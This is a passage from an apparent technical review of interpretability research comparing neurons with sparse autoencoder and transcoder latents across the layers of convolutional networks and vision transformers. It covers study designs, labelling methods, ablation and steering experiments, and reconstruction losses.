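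If SAEs became steadily more useful with depth, layer 3 should have been the hardest place to tell trained from random. These are impressions of a few pictures, without scores, so they can't establish a different pattern, but they are a reason to doubt that the benefit of an SAE rises with each layer.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Unlike the neurons of a trained network, which are fixed, an SAE's latents depend on its random initialization. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) review the evidence from language models in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different initializations learned substantially different latents. Other studies found that the dictionaries still span similar spaces, and that the latents that don't recur contribute little to the reconstruction.

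Ghosh and colleagues paired the latents of SAEs trained on small samples with those of an SAE trained on 500 million activation vectors. The share of latents with a close counterpart rose from 2 per cent with 5 million training vectors to 29 per cent with 50 million. Most of the latents were therefore different, but this would not have been apparent from any of the usual measures. Reconstruction at the smaller sizes was already close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million vectors, and scores for explanations in words did not improve consistently with more data.

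For early vision, instability would be least worrying where a feature is continuous. Two SAEs could divide the loop of curve orientations at different angles, so that none of their curve latents matched, and still represent the same loop. Instability would be more serious for a case like neuron 44 in InceptionV1's second layer, where Gorton's SAE separated brightness gradients from colour contrasts. If a second SAE separated the neuron's responses differently, there would be little reason to prefer either SAE's latents to the neuron itself.

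Stability could also test whether a layer's features lie along its neuron axes. If they do, SAEs trained from different starting points should keep finding those axes. Dictionaries from early layers should then be more reproducible than those from late layers. Training a few SAEs per layer and pairing up their latents would be enough to check this.

*Archetypal SAE*, a 2025 paper by Thomas Fel, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and others on large vision models, proposes making dictionaries more stable by requiring each element to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. This prevents elements from pointing in directions absent from the data, which leaves fewer possible solutions for separate runs to reach. Agreement between runs is necessary for the elements to count as the network's features, but it is not sufficient, because a method that always returned the neurons would also be perfectly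 stable.

### What a comparison across depths has to hold fixed

Comparisons should use equal numbers of neurons and latents, or at least the same expansion factor at every depth. Gorton's expansion factors rose with depth, which by itself could make deeper dictionaries look finer. Scores should describe a typical unit instead of the best one, because the best score rises with the number of units.

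Neurons and latents should both be sampled at random and matched by how often they are active. Otherwise a measure like the monosemanticity score will favor whichever set is sparser. Images from the whole range of activation would be better than top images alone, since neurons are most likely to fail because of weak second meanings.

The metric has to measure the same thing at each depth, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. Two photographs that contain the same edge may have nothing else in common, so a model that compares whole images will give a perfect edge detector a very low score. Cropping each image to the unit's receptive field would help. So would computing colour, texture and category similarity at every layer, and checking each measure against human judgements separately for early and late layers.

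Every layer needs its own random baseline. Suppose dictionary elements beat neurons by 0.10 in both an early and a late layer. If the gap in an untrained copy of the network is 0.09 early and 0.02 late, the method alone could account for nearly all of the early advantage but little of the late one. If the early layer's gap instead falls from 0.09 before training to zero afterwards, training has aligned the neurons with the features, which would be the best evidence yet that neurons suffice there.

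Klindt and colleagues came closest to this design. They used equal numbers of units and an untrained network, but they tested only one layer, on tiny images. Extending their experiment to every layer of InceptionV1 would require SAEs with equal expansion factors and an untrained copy of the network. This would cost far less than another round of human experiments, which could then be used mainly to check the metric.

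## Vision transformers: what counts as an early neuron, and what the layers contain

The case for readable early neurons rests mostly on InceptionV1, and on two facts about that network. Each early neuron depends on a small part of the image, and a layer's neurons are all that the next layer receives. Neither is true of a vision transformer. Attention lets every patch draw on every other patch from the first block on, so early units could in principle respond to whole objects. A block's neurons only add to the residual stream, so the next block also receives the output of earlier blocks.

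The patch grid also matters. InceptionV1's first layer moves its filters two pixels at a time, so some filter position is always within a pixel of a corner in each direction. A transformer with 16-pixel patches moves its filters 16 pixels at a time, so a corner can fall anywhere inside a patch or straddle two, and a filter that matches it in one place will miss it in another. To detect corners everywhere, the model needs many versions of the same detector. The dictionaries that Olshausen and Field trained on image patches needed separate elements for the same reason. If anything, a dictionary should be more useful in a transformer's first blocks than in conv2d0.

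### Three candidates for the neuron

Researchers have used "neuron" for several parts of a vision transformer. The table lists the three main candidates and gives numbers for the Base model with 16-pixel patches.

| Candidate | Number | Does a nonlinearity act on each one separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch-embedding filters | 768 | No |
| Hidden units of the MLP | 3,072 in each block | Yes |
| Coordinates of the residual stream | 768 after each block | No |

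The patch-embedding filters are less comparable to conv2d0's than they look. Each has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 weights and can be displayed as a small colour image, but the filters' outputs become the starting values of the residual stream, so the filters are as arbitrary as the stream's coordinates. They also don't have to be selective, because the layer turns 768 pixel values into 768 numbers and can keep all the information, whereas conv2d0 reduces 147 values at each position to 64.

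This probably explains why Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) reported in *Vision Transformer Visualization* that these embeddings, unlike the first layer of a convolutional network, "already carry rich semantic details". A single linear map applied to one patch can't recognise objects. It more likely preserves the pixel detail that later blocks use to recognise them.

That leaves the hidden units, the only candidate whose axes a nonlinearity singles out. If *x* is the normalised vector at one patch, the MLP computes

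$$h = \mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i h_i w_i + b_{\text{out}}$$

GELU is a smooth version of the ReLU. The number *h*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the direction that the neuron adds to the stream. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses the same definition for newer models, in which each hidden value is the product of two numbers.

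The sum has the same form as an SAE's decoder. The MLP uses 3,072 neurons to write to a 768-number stream, an expansion factor of 4. The difference is that its neurons were trained to help the model with its task, with no reward for being sparse or easy to interpret.

Feature visualisation also works better on the hidden units. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that the standard technique produced uninterpretable images for keys, queries and values, the vectors that attention uses to decide which patches to read and what to copy from them. It worked for the wider feed-forward layers (the MLPs). The paper attributes the failure to the smaller number of dimensions. Another reason may be that rotating an attention head's keys and queries together leaves their dot products unchanged.

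Even so, researchers have studied these neurons much less than attention maps, as *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) points out. Several studies that refer to neurons examine something else, often the 768 *outputs* of an MLP. These outputs belong with the residual coordinates, because the block adds each one to the corresponding coordinate of the residual stream.

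Hidden neurons can each have one clear meaning even when the outputs they write to do not. Suppose one hidden neuron detects green and writes (1, 1) to two output coordinates, and another detects stripes and writes (1, −1). A patch with green at strength 3 and stripes at strength 2 gives the outputs (5, 1). The first output rises with both green and stripes, while the second rises with green but falls with stripes.

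### Word labels for every block

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) labelled 768 units in each of the 12 blocks of four vision transformers. The models have the same architecture but were trained differently. One learned from labelled images, CLIP from captioned images, DINOv2 from unlabelled images, and MAE by filling in missing parts of images.

The labels come from CLIP-Dissect, a method that Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng introduced in 2023. It needs no images with hand-marked regions, unlike Network Dissection:

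1. Run a large set of images through the model and record how strongly each unit responds. Dorszewski and colleagues used 113,305 images.
2. Use CLIP, which can measure how well a text fits an image, to compare every image with a list of 20,000 common English words.
3. Give each unit the word that best fits the images that activate it most, with a penalty for words that fit images in general.

If *B* is the set of images that activate the unit most, the score of a word *c* is

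$$\text{score}(c) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[p(c \mid B)\big] - \lambda \log p(c)$$

Without the second term, a word that suited almost any photograph could become the label of almost any unit.

Colours were the largest category in the first block of all four models and had nearly disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in early and middle blocks, and accounted for almost half of the labelled units in the middle of MAE. Objects, animals and plants dominated the late blocks. The units' top images also scored higher for visual complexity in deeper blocks, according to a network trained on human ratings, although in DINOv2 complexity peaked in the middle. ResNet50, a convolutional network, followed much the same progression. These transformers can attend to the whole image from the start, but they do not begin by detecting objects.

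Early blocks also had fewer distinct labels, under 100 in most models, while late blocks had about twice as many. In the first block of the model trained on labelled images, 19 units had the label "green".

Part of this difference probably comes from the vocabulary. Of the 1,450 words used as labels, 45 name colours and 74 name textures or materials, while 449 name objects and machines. A unit for green above an edge and a unit for green below an edge would both get the label "green". CLIP also scores whole images, so it can detect that a picture is mostly green but not that one patch contains a corner. An early block could therefore have as many different features as a late one and still receive fewer distinct labels.

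In this study, the team kept only labels that scored above the average for their own block, which guarantees a similar number of labelled units at every depth. The results therefore don't show that early units are simple and so readable. Suppose the scores in one block are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2, and those in another between 0.2 and 0.4. Half of the units in each block would score above its average. With the fixed cutoff of 0.16 that Oikarinen and Weng recommended after a user study, 40 per cent would pass in the first block and all of them in the second.

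In the actual models, an average of 309 to 331 units per block passed, with little variation. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their rule hides differences in interpretability between layers. They chose it to compare the kinds of concept in each layer, and it is reasonable for that purpose.

The cutoffs are more informative because each one is a block's average score. In the model trained on labelled images, they average 0.17 and vary by about 0.01 from block to block. A word from the list therefore fits the average early unit about as well as the average late one. The variation is larger in DINOv2, at 0.04, but the published summary does not show whether scores rise or fall with depth.

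All of these units are MLP outputs, which we can tell from their number because each block has 3,072 hidden units. The study is good evidence about what each block contains, but it can't show whether the neurons in the early blocks are readable, because it didn't label them.

### What sparse autoencoders find in each layer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is the most thorough study of SAE latents by depth. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of three Base-size models (CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on labelled images). They labelled 200 latents per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total across 11 layers in each model. Layers are numbered from 0.

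The progression resembles the one Dorszewski and colleagues found. Colours and lines are common in the early layers, and objects and their parts become common later. One latent in layer 5, for instance, responds to the foreheads of various animals. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes a similar order in a larger, 24-layer CLIP model, with position and colour at layer 2, objects in the middle, and whole scenes near the end.

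The early latents are more local than the architecture requires. A latent in layer 0 detects L-shaped corners that line up with the patch grid, but misses the same corners when they fall across several patches. This problem is expected with 16-pixel steps, and a convolutional filter largely avoids it.

Many early latents looked meaningless when the team viewed whole images, because the latents were active in only a few patches, sometimes just one. When the team displayed those patches separately, the pattern was usually clear. Zimmermann and colleagues showed observers whole photographs, which may partly explain why they found that scores rose with depth in vision transformers.

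#### Curves and positions

The team also repeated the Circuits team's test with drawn curves. In the second layer of the model trained on labelled images, each curve latent responded to a particular range of angles, and together they covered the full circle. The team traced which latents influence one another and found a sequence much like InceptionV1's. Colour contrasts in layer 0 feed a line detector in layer 1, which feeds a curve detector in layer 2, which helps build a detector for the upper half of a curve in layer 3.

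The resemblance is real but weaker than it sounds. Each drawn curve fitted inside one patch, so it was at most 16 pixels wide, closer in size to the tiny curves of conv2d2 than to the curves in mixed3b, which have a radius of about 60 pixels. For each angle, the team also kept only the highest activation over all patches and degrees of curvature, so a latent could miss most curves at its preferred angle and still produce a perfect tuning curve.

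Other latents respond to a position in the image, regardless of what appears there. In early layers they respond to particular rows, columns or small groups of patches, and in later layers to more diffuse areas. Unlike InceptionV1, a vision transformer gives each patch a position vector at the start, which makes this information available to every block.

To find these latents, the team measured the mutual information between each latent's activity and the patch's position, with a cutoff of 0.05. On a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a latent that is always active in one row and never elsewhere scores 0.26. A latent that marks exactly one patch scores only 0.03, because it is inactive on almost every patch. The cutoff would therefore exclude the most precise detectors.

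Position features make it harder to interpret early neurons from photographs. If a neuron responds to the left edge of the image, its maximally activating images may have no subject, colour or texture in common. An observer who doesn't know where the neuron was active would reasonably call it polysemantic.

#### How many latents each layer needs

Deeper layers, except for the last two, needed either larger dictionaries or more active latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Growth in the number of features with depth would explain this. But the residual stream adds up the blocks' outputs, so a late layer could contain more features simply because it still contains the early ones, even if no single block computed many.

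A transcoder avoids this problem by approximating one MLP instead of the whole stream. It takes the MLP's input and predicts its output from a few active latents. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on two CLIP models. These predict each MLP's output using latents from all earlier layers as well as its own. Every layer had an expansion factor of 16, and the best version had 128 active latents per patch.

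For the CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, the transcoders reproduced at least 96 per cent of the variance in the first and last layers but only about 86 per cent around layers 7 to 9. The middle layers did worse even though their predictions can use more active latents, up to 9 × 128 = 1,152 for layer 8 compared with 128 for layer 0. So the early MLPs are easier to approximate sparsely than the middle ones, by more than the percentages suggest. This might be because their own neurons are already sparse and clear, or because they compute something simple in a tangled way. The study did not test keeping only the 128 most active neurons, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

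### Latents against "raw neurons"

The residual replacement study comes closest to comparing neurons and latents at every depth. For each layer, the team drew 640 units at random from the SAE's latents and what it calls "raw neurons". Raters who did not know which kind they were seeing judged whether each unit was interpretable, scoring 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. The raters were the researchers and, separately, 16 students with no background in the subject. Both groups found the latents significantly more interpretable in every layer.

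This result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that neurons suffice in the early layers of a vision transformer, because the paper never defines its raw neurons. They are presumably the coordinates of the residual stream, since the SAEs work on that stream. Those coordinates would probably have done worse than the latents even if every hidden unit in the model had one clear meaning.

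The ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle. Some of the middle latents responded to abstract things, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point, which people took a long time to recognise. In the comparison of trained and random SAEs on CLIP, latents in the middle layers were also the most ambiguous. Clarity may therefore dip in the middle of these models, and a single straight line fitted through all the layers would not show the dip.

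The same team also compared coordinates and latents as building blocks for circuits. A circuit here is a small set of units in each layer, chosen because they influence the model's score for one category. Faithfulness is the share of that score that a circuit reproduces on its own, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

| Model | Circuits of "neurons" | Circuits of latents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled images | 61.4% | 94.1% |
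| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

One such circuit, for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, runs from green colour in layers 0 to 5, through round shapes in layer 6 and round fruits in layer 8, to a latent for Granny Smiths in layer 9.

The comparison shows that a few latents capture more of the computation than a few residual coordinates do. This is unsurprising if the coordinates are arbitrary, because each feature is then spread over hundreds of them. The latents also have an advantage because their circuits can include an SAE's reconstruction error as a single unit, which contains everything the SAE failed to explain in that layer. The published scores don't show how much of the circuits' success depends on these error units.

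### Categories in the class token

Some studies train SAEs only on the class token, the extra vector from which the model predicts the image's category. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained one for each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. They tested whether latents correspond to broader categories in WordNet, the hierarchy of terms from which ImageNet draws its categories.

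For each latent, they found the smallest WordNet category containing every ImageNet class that activates the latent. The latent's coverage is the share of that category's ImageNet classes that activate it. One latent in layer 24 responded to seven of ImageNet's 59 bird classes, so its coverage was 0.119.

Most latents in layer 24 responded either to one class or to many unrelated ones. In layer 36, there were 90 latents that each responded to multiple classes making up a complete category, such as warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays. Some of these categories are very small. ImageNet has only two classes of whale, so a latent that responds to just those two covers the whole category.

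The early layers contained almost nothing to analyse. The SAEs rebuilt the class token nearly perfectly with very few active latents, and a linear classifier trained on it performed badly. This makes sense because the token starts with the same values for every image and learns about the picture only as attention copies information into it. (The paper's discussion says that early layers match the hierarchy better, which contradicts its results.)

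So the class token is the wrong place to look for early vision, whatever it reveals about late layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* also used the class token to compare SAEs across layers. Extending that comparison to the first layers might find little, even if the patches there contained many clear features.

### Looking for a concept instead of a label

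All of these studies start with a unit and try to work out what it responds to. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, instead starts with a named concept and looks for the smallest set of SAE latents that identifies it. The SAEs describe what transformer blocks inside SDXL-Turbo, a text-to-image model, add to their input, though SDXL-Turbo is not a vision transformer of the kind discussed so far.

For each of 20 objects, Baker generated 25 images and used a segmentation model to mark the patches that showed the object. Baker then ranked latents by how much larger their share of the total activity was on that object than on the others. Finally, Baker trained simple classifiers to separate patches inside the object from patches outside it, and looked for the fewest latents, up to 64, that gave 95 per cent of the accuracy of a classifier using every latent.

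Some objects seem to have an obvious set of latents. Baker used latents selected by four methods to add objects to other pictures. For frogs, rabbits and waterfalls, all four methods gave exactly the same scores, so the selected latents were almost certainly the same. The results differed for the sea and for trees.

The 95 per cent rule can make the sets too small. If an object fills a tenth of the patches, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 90 per cent of the time. If the full classifier reaches 94 per cent, the target is 89.3 per cent, and a single useless latent would meet it. A measure that gave equal weight to accuracy inside the object and accuracy outside it would avoid this.

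Baker compared only a few blocks and did not run the search on the model's own neurons. Doing so would need no new method, since two of the rival selection techniques come from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which applied them to neurons in language models. Searching both neurons and SAE latents at every depth would directly measure whether, and at what depth, concepts start to need fewer latents than neurons. For example, "green" might need one neuron or one latent in block 1, while "dog" might need 20 neurons but only one latent in block 10. Baker concedes that features may be less polysemantic than people assume, in which case SAEs might be unnecessary.

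### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have scored MLP neurons against dictionary latents in every layer of a vision transformer. In language models, where researchers have compared the two, the latents score higher on standard interpretability tests. Yet *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise", and that the latents that change from one training run to the next are mostly those that don't align with a neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that every new dictionary method should be compared with MLP neurons to show how much the dictionary adds.

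Of the two halves of the comparison, the dictionaries are easier to find for vision models. Besides the work of Chatzoudis and colleagues, *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) trains transcoders for a vision transformer's MLP layers on ImageNet. These transcoders keep 1,024 latents active at once, a third of the number of hidden units in a Base-size MLP, so they are not very sparse. Studying the neurons requires no additional training.

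A fair study would have to compare neurons with a dictionary for the same MLP. Comparing them with an SAE on the residual stream would be unfair, because the stream at block 6 contains features that attention or earlier MLPs put there. The neurons of block 6 may have nothing to do with those features, so the comparison shouldn't penalize them for not representing them. An SAE trained on the MLP's 3,072 hidden activations would decompose the same activations that the neurons make up, and would show how many of its features are axis-aligned. A transcoder with 3,072 latents would test whether a different set of units of the same size can perform the MLP's computation in a more interpretable way.

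To match neurons and latents by how often they are active, the study would have to decide in advance when a neuron counts as active, because a GELU rarely outputs exactly zero and can output values down to about −0.17.

Observers should see the active patch outlined within its image. One could test whether an early unit is local by replacing the surrounding patches with those of another image and checking whether the unit still responds. Shifting the image one pixel at a time would show how much the unit depends on the patch grid. Neither test is needed for conv2d0, where the filter size determines how much of the image a neuron depends on.

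A random rotation of the hidden activations would be a useful control in addition to an untrained copy of the model, because it keeps all the information but destroys the neuron axes. If neurons score no higher than rotated directions, the nonlinearity has not made them meaningful.

The study would also need more than one automated score, given the disagreements that Chiaburu and colleagues found.

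All of this is feasible. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 70 per cent of units being clear requires about 350 units of each kind per layer. The residual replacement study came close to that with 640 ratings per layer. Its SAEs each took 12 to 14 hours to train on a single consumer graphics card. Hidden activations are four times as long as residual vectors, so an SAE trained on them with the same number of latents would take roughly four times the computation.

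If neurons suffice in the early blocks, they should score about as well as the latents there and clearly better than rotated directions, and the gap between neurons and latents should widen in later blocks. But neurons may not suffice in the early blocks. Elhage and colleagues found that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, and a vision transformer's first MLP also has to handle many variants of the same simple pattern, one for each position within a patch.

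## Interventions: which units the network uses

A unit can respond to only one thing and still have no effect on the model's output. Later layers may give it tiny weights, or other units may cancel its contribution. Its effect can also be the opposite of what its label suggests. For example, a clear whisker detector might mainly lower the score for "car". To measure a unit's effect, researchers switch it off or turn it up and see how the output changes.

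Let *x* be a layer's activation vector and *g* the rest of the network. Switching off, or ablating, a latent with activation *z*ᵢ and dictionary element *d*ᵢ has the effect

$$\delta_i = g(x - z_i d_i) - g(x)$$

For a neuron, *z*ᵢ is its activation and *d*ᵢ is its own axis. Steering replaces *z*ᵢ with a high value instead of zero.

In the two-neuron layer used earlier to explain SAEs, a car front at strength 5 gave *x* = (3, 4). Ablating the car latent leaves (0, 0). Ablating the first neuron leaves (0, 4), which is what a dog snout at strength 4 would produce. So ablating a polysemantic neuron can make the activations indicate a feature that isn't in the image, as well as damage the representation of one that is.

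A large effect from removing a unit doesn't prove that the network uses that particular unit, because removing any direction that overlaps with the ones it uses will change the output. SAE latents also differ from one training run to the next. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that only 29 per cent of a vision SAE's latents had a close counterpart (a cosine similarity above 0.7) in an SAE trained from a different random initialization.

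*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes a check for whether the effect of ablating a latent carries over to an SAE trained with a different seed. The check compares the effect of ablating the latent with the effect of ablating its match in the second SAE, and divides the squared distance between the two effects by the squared size of the first. The match passes if the result is 0.25 or less, so an effect in the same direction but half the size just passes. Because one SAE may split a feature that another represents with a single latent, the check also tries combinations of several latents.

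### Active neurons and contributing neurons

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each neuron of ResNet-50 contributes to the score of the model's top category, across 50,000 images. It uses Integrated Gradients, which divides that score among a layer's neurons so that the positive and negative contributions add up to the total.

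At every depth, contributions were concentrated in fewer neurons than activity was, and this concentration increased in deeper layers. In early layers, neurons with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this tendency weakened with depth.

Early neurons are hard to test by ablation. An edge detector may raise a category's score at one position in the image and lower it at another, so switching it off everywhere combines the two effects. The net change could be small even if the network depends on the neuron.

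The team then trained an SAE on the contributions instead of the activations, to find groups of neurons that act together. For the category "black widow", removing the 2 per cent of neurons with the most weight in the relevant groups greatly reduced accuracy on that category and left other categories largely unaffected. When the groups came from activations, the team had to remove more neurons for the same effect. The units removed are still neurons, and the SAE only identifies which of them work together. But the team chose groups by how well they tracked a category, which suits late layers much better than early ones.

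In a transformer, a heatmap of an SAE latent's activity may also not show what made the latent fire. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of a large CLIP model and tested which image patches were enough to restore a latent's activation. Patches chosen by tracing the computation backwards restored it much better than the patches where the latent was most active.

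### Steering CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on the residual stream at each of the 12 layers of a CLIP model. They compared these latents directly with the stream's 768 coordinates, which they call neurons, so the comparison doesn't cover the model's real neurons.

The team used CLIP's matching of images to text to express its output as probabilities over 5,000 words. They set a unit to the same high value on every patch and measured its steerability:

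$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

*P*ᵢ(*v*) and *P̃*ᵢ(*v*) are the probabilities of word *v* for image *i* before and after steering. (The printed formula omits the sum over words, but the paper's explanation requires it.) The score is about 1 if steering moves nearly all the probability to one word, and about 1/*n* if it spreads the probability evenly over *n* words. The team called a unit steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than ten words.

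In the deeper layers, 10 to 15 per cent of units were steerable, with similar proportions for latents and coordinates. At layer 11, the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled latents were steerable. About 100 of these could push all the probability onto a single concept, such as "dragon".

In a sample of a quarter of the units at layer 11, steering latents reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, and steering coordinates reached about 50. But the sample contained about 12,300 latents and only 192 coordinates, which works out to one word for every 22 latents and one for every four coordinates. The higher rate doesn't make the coordinates better, since a larger set will contain more duplicates, but the elevenfold gap comes from the number of latents, not their quality. Steering along 12,300 random directions would have shown how much the SAE's training added.

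Like other scores based on words, the measure favours late layers, so a low score in layer 0 wouldn't mean that the network doesn't use the unit. A unit can also score high and still have more than one meaning, because the measure treats the pair "carrot" and "organization" the same as a pair of closely related words.

### Suppressing an attribute at every layer

The same team ran an ablation test at all 12 layers. One task was to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female without being misled by blond hair. The team selected units that were more active on photographs of blond people, set them to zero, and measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst. A second task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds despite misleading backgrounds.

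The table gives the worst group's accuracy on the first task with ordinary ReLU SAEs. The selection rule allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to 4 per cent. Without ablation, the worst group's accuracy is 77.8 per cent.

| Layer | Latents ablated | Coordinates ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 79.4% | 77.8% |
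| 5 | 80.6% | 77.8% |
| 6 | 81.1% | 77.8% |
| 7 | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| 8 | 82.8% | 77.8% |
| 9 | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| 10 | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| 11 | 83.3% | 79.4% |

The changeover seems to happen at layer 2, since coordinates do at least as well as latents before it and latents do better in every layer from then on. The results for birds partly agree. The same type of SAE made no difference at layers 0 and 1, helped from layer 2 on, and helped most at layer 5, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4 to 36.6 per cent. But ablating coordinates changed nothing at any layer.

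I would not read much into the exact layer, though, and neither test is suited to finding one.

The accuracies move in steps of 0.56 points, so the worst group in the first task has 180 photographs. The coordinates' lead at layer 0 amounts to two of them. In the bird task, a TopK SAE raised accuracy to 30.8 per cent at layer 1, before the supposed changeover from coordinates to SAE features.

The comparison is also biased against the coordinates. The team selected units that were more active when the attribute was present, but a residual coordinate can signal blond hair just as well by decreasing. Zero also means that the feature is absent in the case of a latent, but it has no such meaning for a coordinate.

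Ablating random latents hardly changed the results, which shows that the selection rule found relevant ones. The best layer is less clear. Joseph and colleagues suggest that widespread features such as backgrounds are easiest to isolate in early layers, and local ones such as hair in later layers. If so, the best layer depends on the attribute, and a fair test of early layers would try to suppress a colour or an edge angle.

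### Edits close to the output

Stevens and colleagues edited SAE latents at layer 11 of 12 in two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. Their procedure stores the SAE's reconstruction error *e* and adds it back after the edit. If *z* holds the original latents and *z*′ the edited ones, the new activation vector is

$$x' = e + W_{\text{dec}}z' + b = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

The error cancels out, so the edit moves *x* only along the chosen dictionary elements.

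For CLIP, the team trained a linear classifier that recognised 200 bird species with 79.9 per cent accuracy. Suppressing a latent for blue feathers changed the prediction for one photograph from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a latent for a black necklace pattern changed a prediction from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler.

For DINOv2, a linear classifier labelled each patch with one of 151 categories. Suppressing a sand latent in every patch changed the labels of the sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels mostly unchanged. Suppressing a car latent removed the cars from the labelling, but also a van.

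These edits show that some late latents affect the output in ways that match their labels. The unchanged patches serve as a control within each image. But the evidence consists of individual examples found by exploring the latents by hand. The paper gives no success rate and doesn't compare the edits with ablations of random latents or neurons. Little computation also remains after layer 11 for an edit to disturb, so success there is weak evidence about early layers.

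*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger count, although without interventions. Across all 40 layers of a DINOv2 model, 479 of 491,520 latents covered a complete WordNet category, compared with six of the same number of random vectors and none of the 61,440 original coordinates. The random vectors rule out dictionary size as the explanation. But the study uses only the class token, so its counts can't support conclusions about early layers.

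The team also trained linear classifiers on the final-layer latents. Compared with classifiers using the original output, ImageNet accuracy rose from 83.2 to 83.8 per cent for DINOv2 and from 79.7 to 81.9 per cent for CLIP, but fell from 80.1 to 78.3 per cent for a ResNet. The latents therefore keep most of what a classifier needs at that depth, though the fact that a new classifier can use them doesn't show that the original model does.

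For convolutional networks, Colin and colleagues estimated how much the units in their human experiments matter to the output. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activate it most and multiplied its activation by the output's sensitivity to it. In ResNet50, dictionary elements and their matched neurons did not differ significantly in importance (*p* = 0.36). In VGG16, the dictionary elements mattered slightly more (*p* = 0.001), by about 0.4 standard deviations of the difference.

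So the elements were clearer without being less relevant. However, the estimate describes small changes, and switching a unit off is a large one. The estimate also averages over all layers, so it could miss a disadvantage that exists only in the first few.

### What reconstruction leaves out

Every SAE loses part of the activity it describes. Researchers can measure how much this affects the model by replacing a layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction and running the rest of the model. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Prisma*, a software toolkit for vision models, for SAEs at all 12 layers of a DINO model. They measured the model's classification loss, which is 1.885 without an SAE.

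| Layer | Variance explained | Average active latents | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 507 | +0.051 |
| 1 | 95% | 549 | +0.113 |
| 2 | 95% | 812 | +0.121 |
| 3 | 95% | 989 | +0.077 |
| 4 | 99% | 876 | −0.002 |
| 5 | 98% | 1,001 | −0.010 |
| 6 | 99% | 962 | −0.013 |
| 7 | 98% | 1,086 | −0.016 |
| 8 | 90% | 530 | +0.093 |
| 9 | 99% | 1,105 | +0.009 |
| 10 | 99% | 835 | −0.001 |
| 11 | 99% | 1,085 | +0.026 |

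An increase of 0.121 means that the probability the model gives to the correct category falls by about 11 per cent on average. The first four layers all lose performance, while most later ones lose little or none. Layer 8 is an exception, but its SAE has unusually few active latents. Layers 2 and 10 have similar numbers of active latents, yet the increase is 0.121 at layer 2 and zero at layer 10. An error at layer 2 passes through more blocks, which could make it grow.

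For this model, then, leaving the original basis costs most in the early layers. That supports keeping the neurons there, if they are readable.

In layers 4 to 7, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction slightly improved the loss. Joseph and colleagues suggest that SAEs may remove noise. But a perfect reconstruction would not change what the model computes, so even an improvement in the loss shows that the reconstruction is imperfect.

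The good results in the middle layers also come from SAEs that aren't very sparse. In nine of the twelve layers, a person would have to read more active latents, on average, than the 768 numbers in the vector they describe. When the team limited SAEs on CLIP to 64 active latents, the SAEs explained 68 to 83 per cent of the variance, with no steady trend across layers. A bigger dictionary may not help. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, SAEs with about 20 active latents explained roughly 75 per cent of the variance at layer 11 of a larger CLIP model, whether they had as many latents as the layer has coordinates or 64 times as many.

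Explained variance can itself be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines a vision model in which a few patches have enormous activation vectors, and a single direction accounts for 96.19 per cent of the variance. An SAE can therefore score well by reconstructing little more than that direction. The SAE in the study missed only 1.3 per cent of the total variance, but the other directions hold only 3.81 per cent, so it failed to explain 34 per cent (1.3/3.81) of the variance in them.

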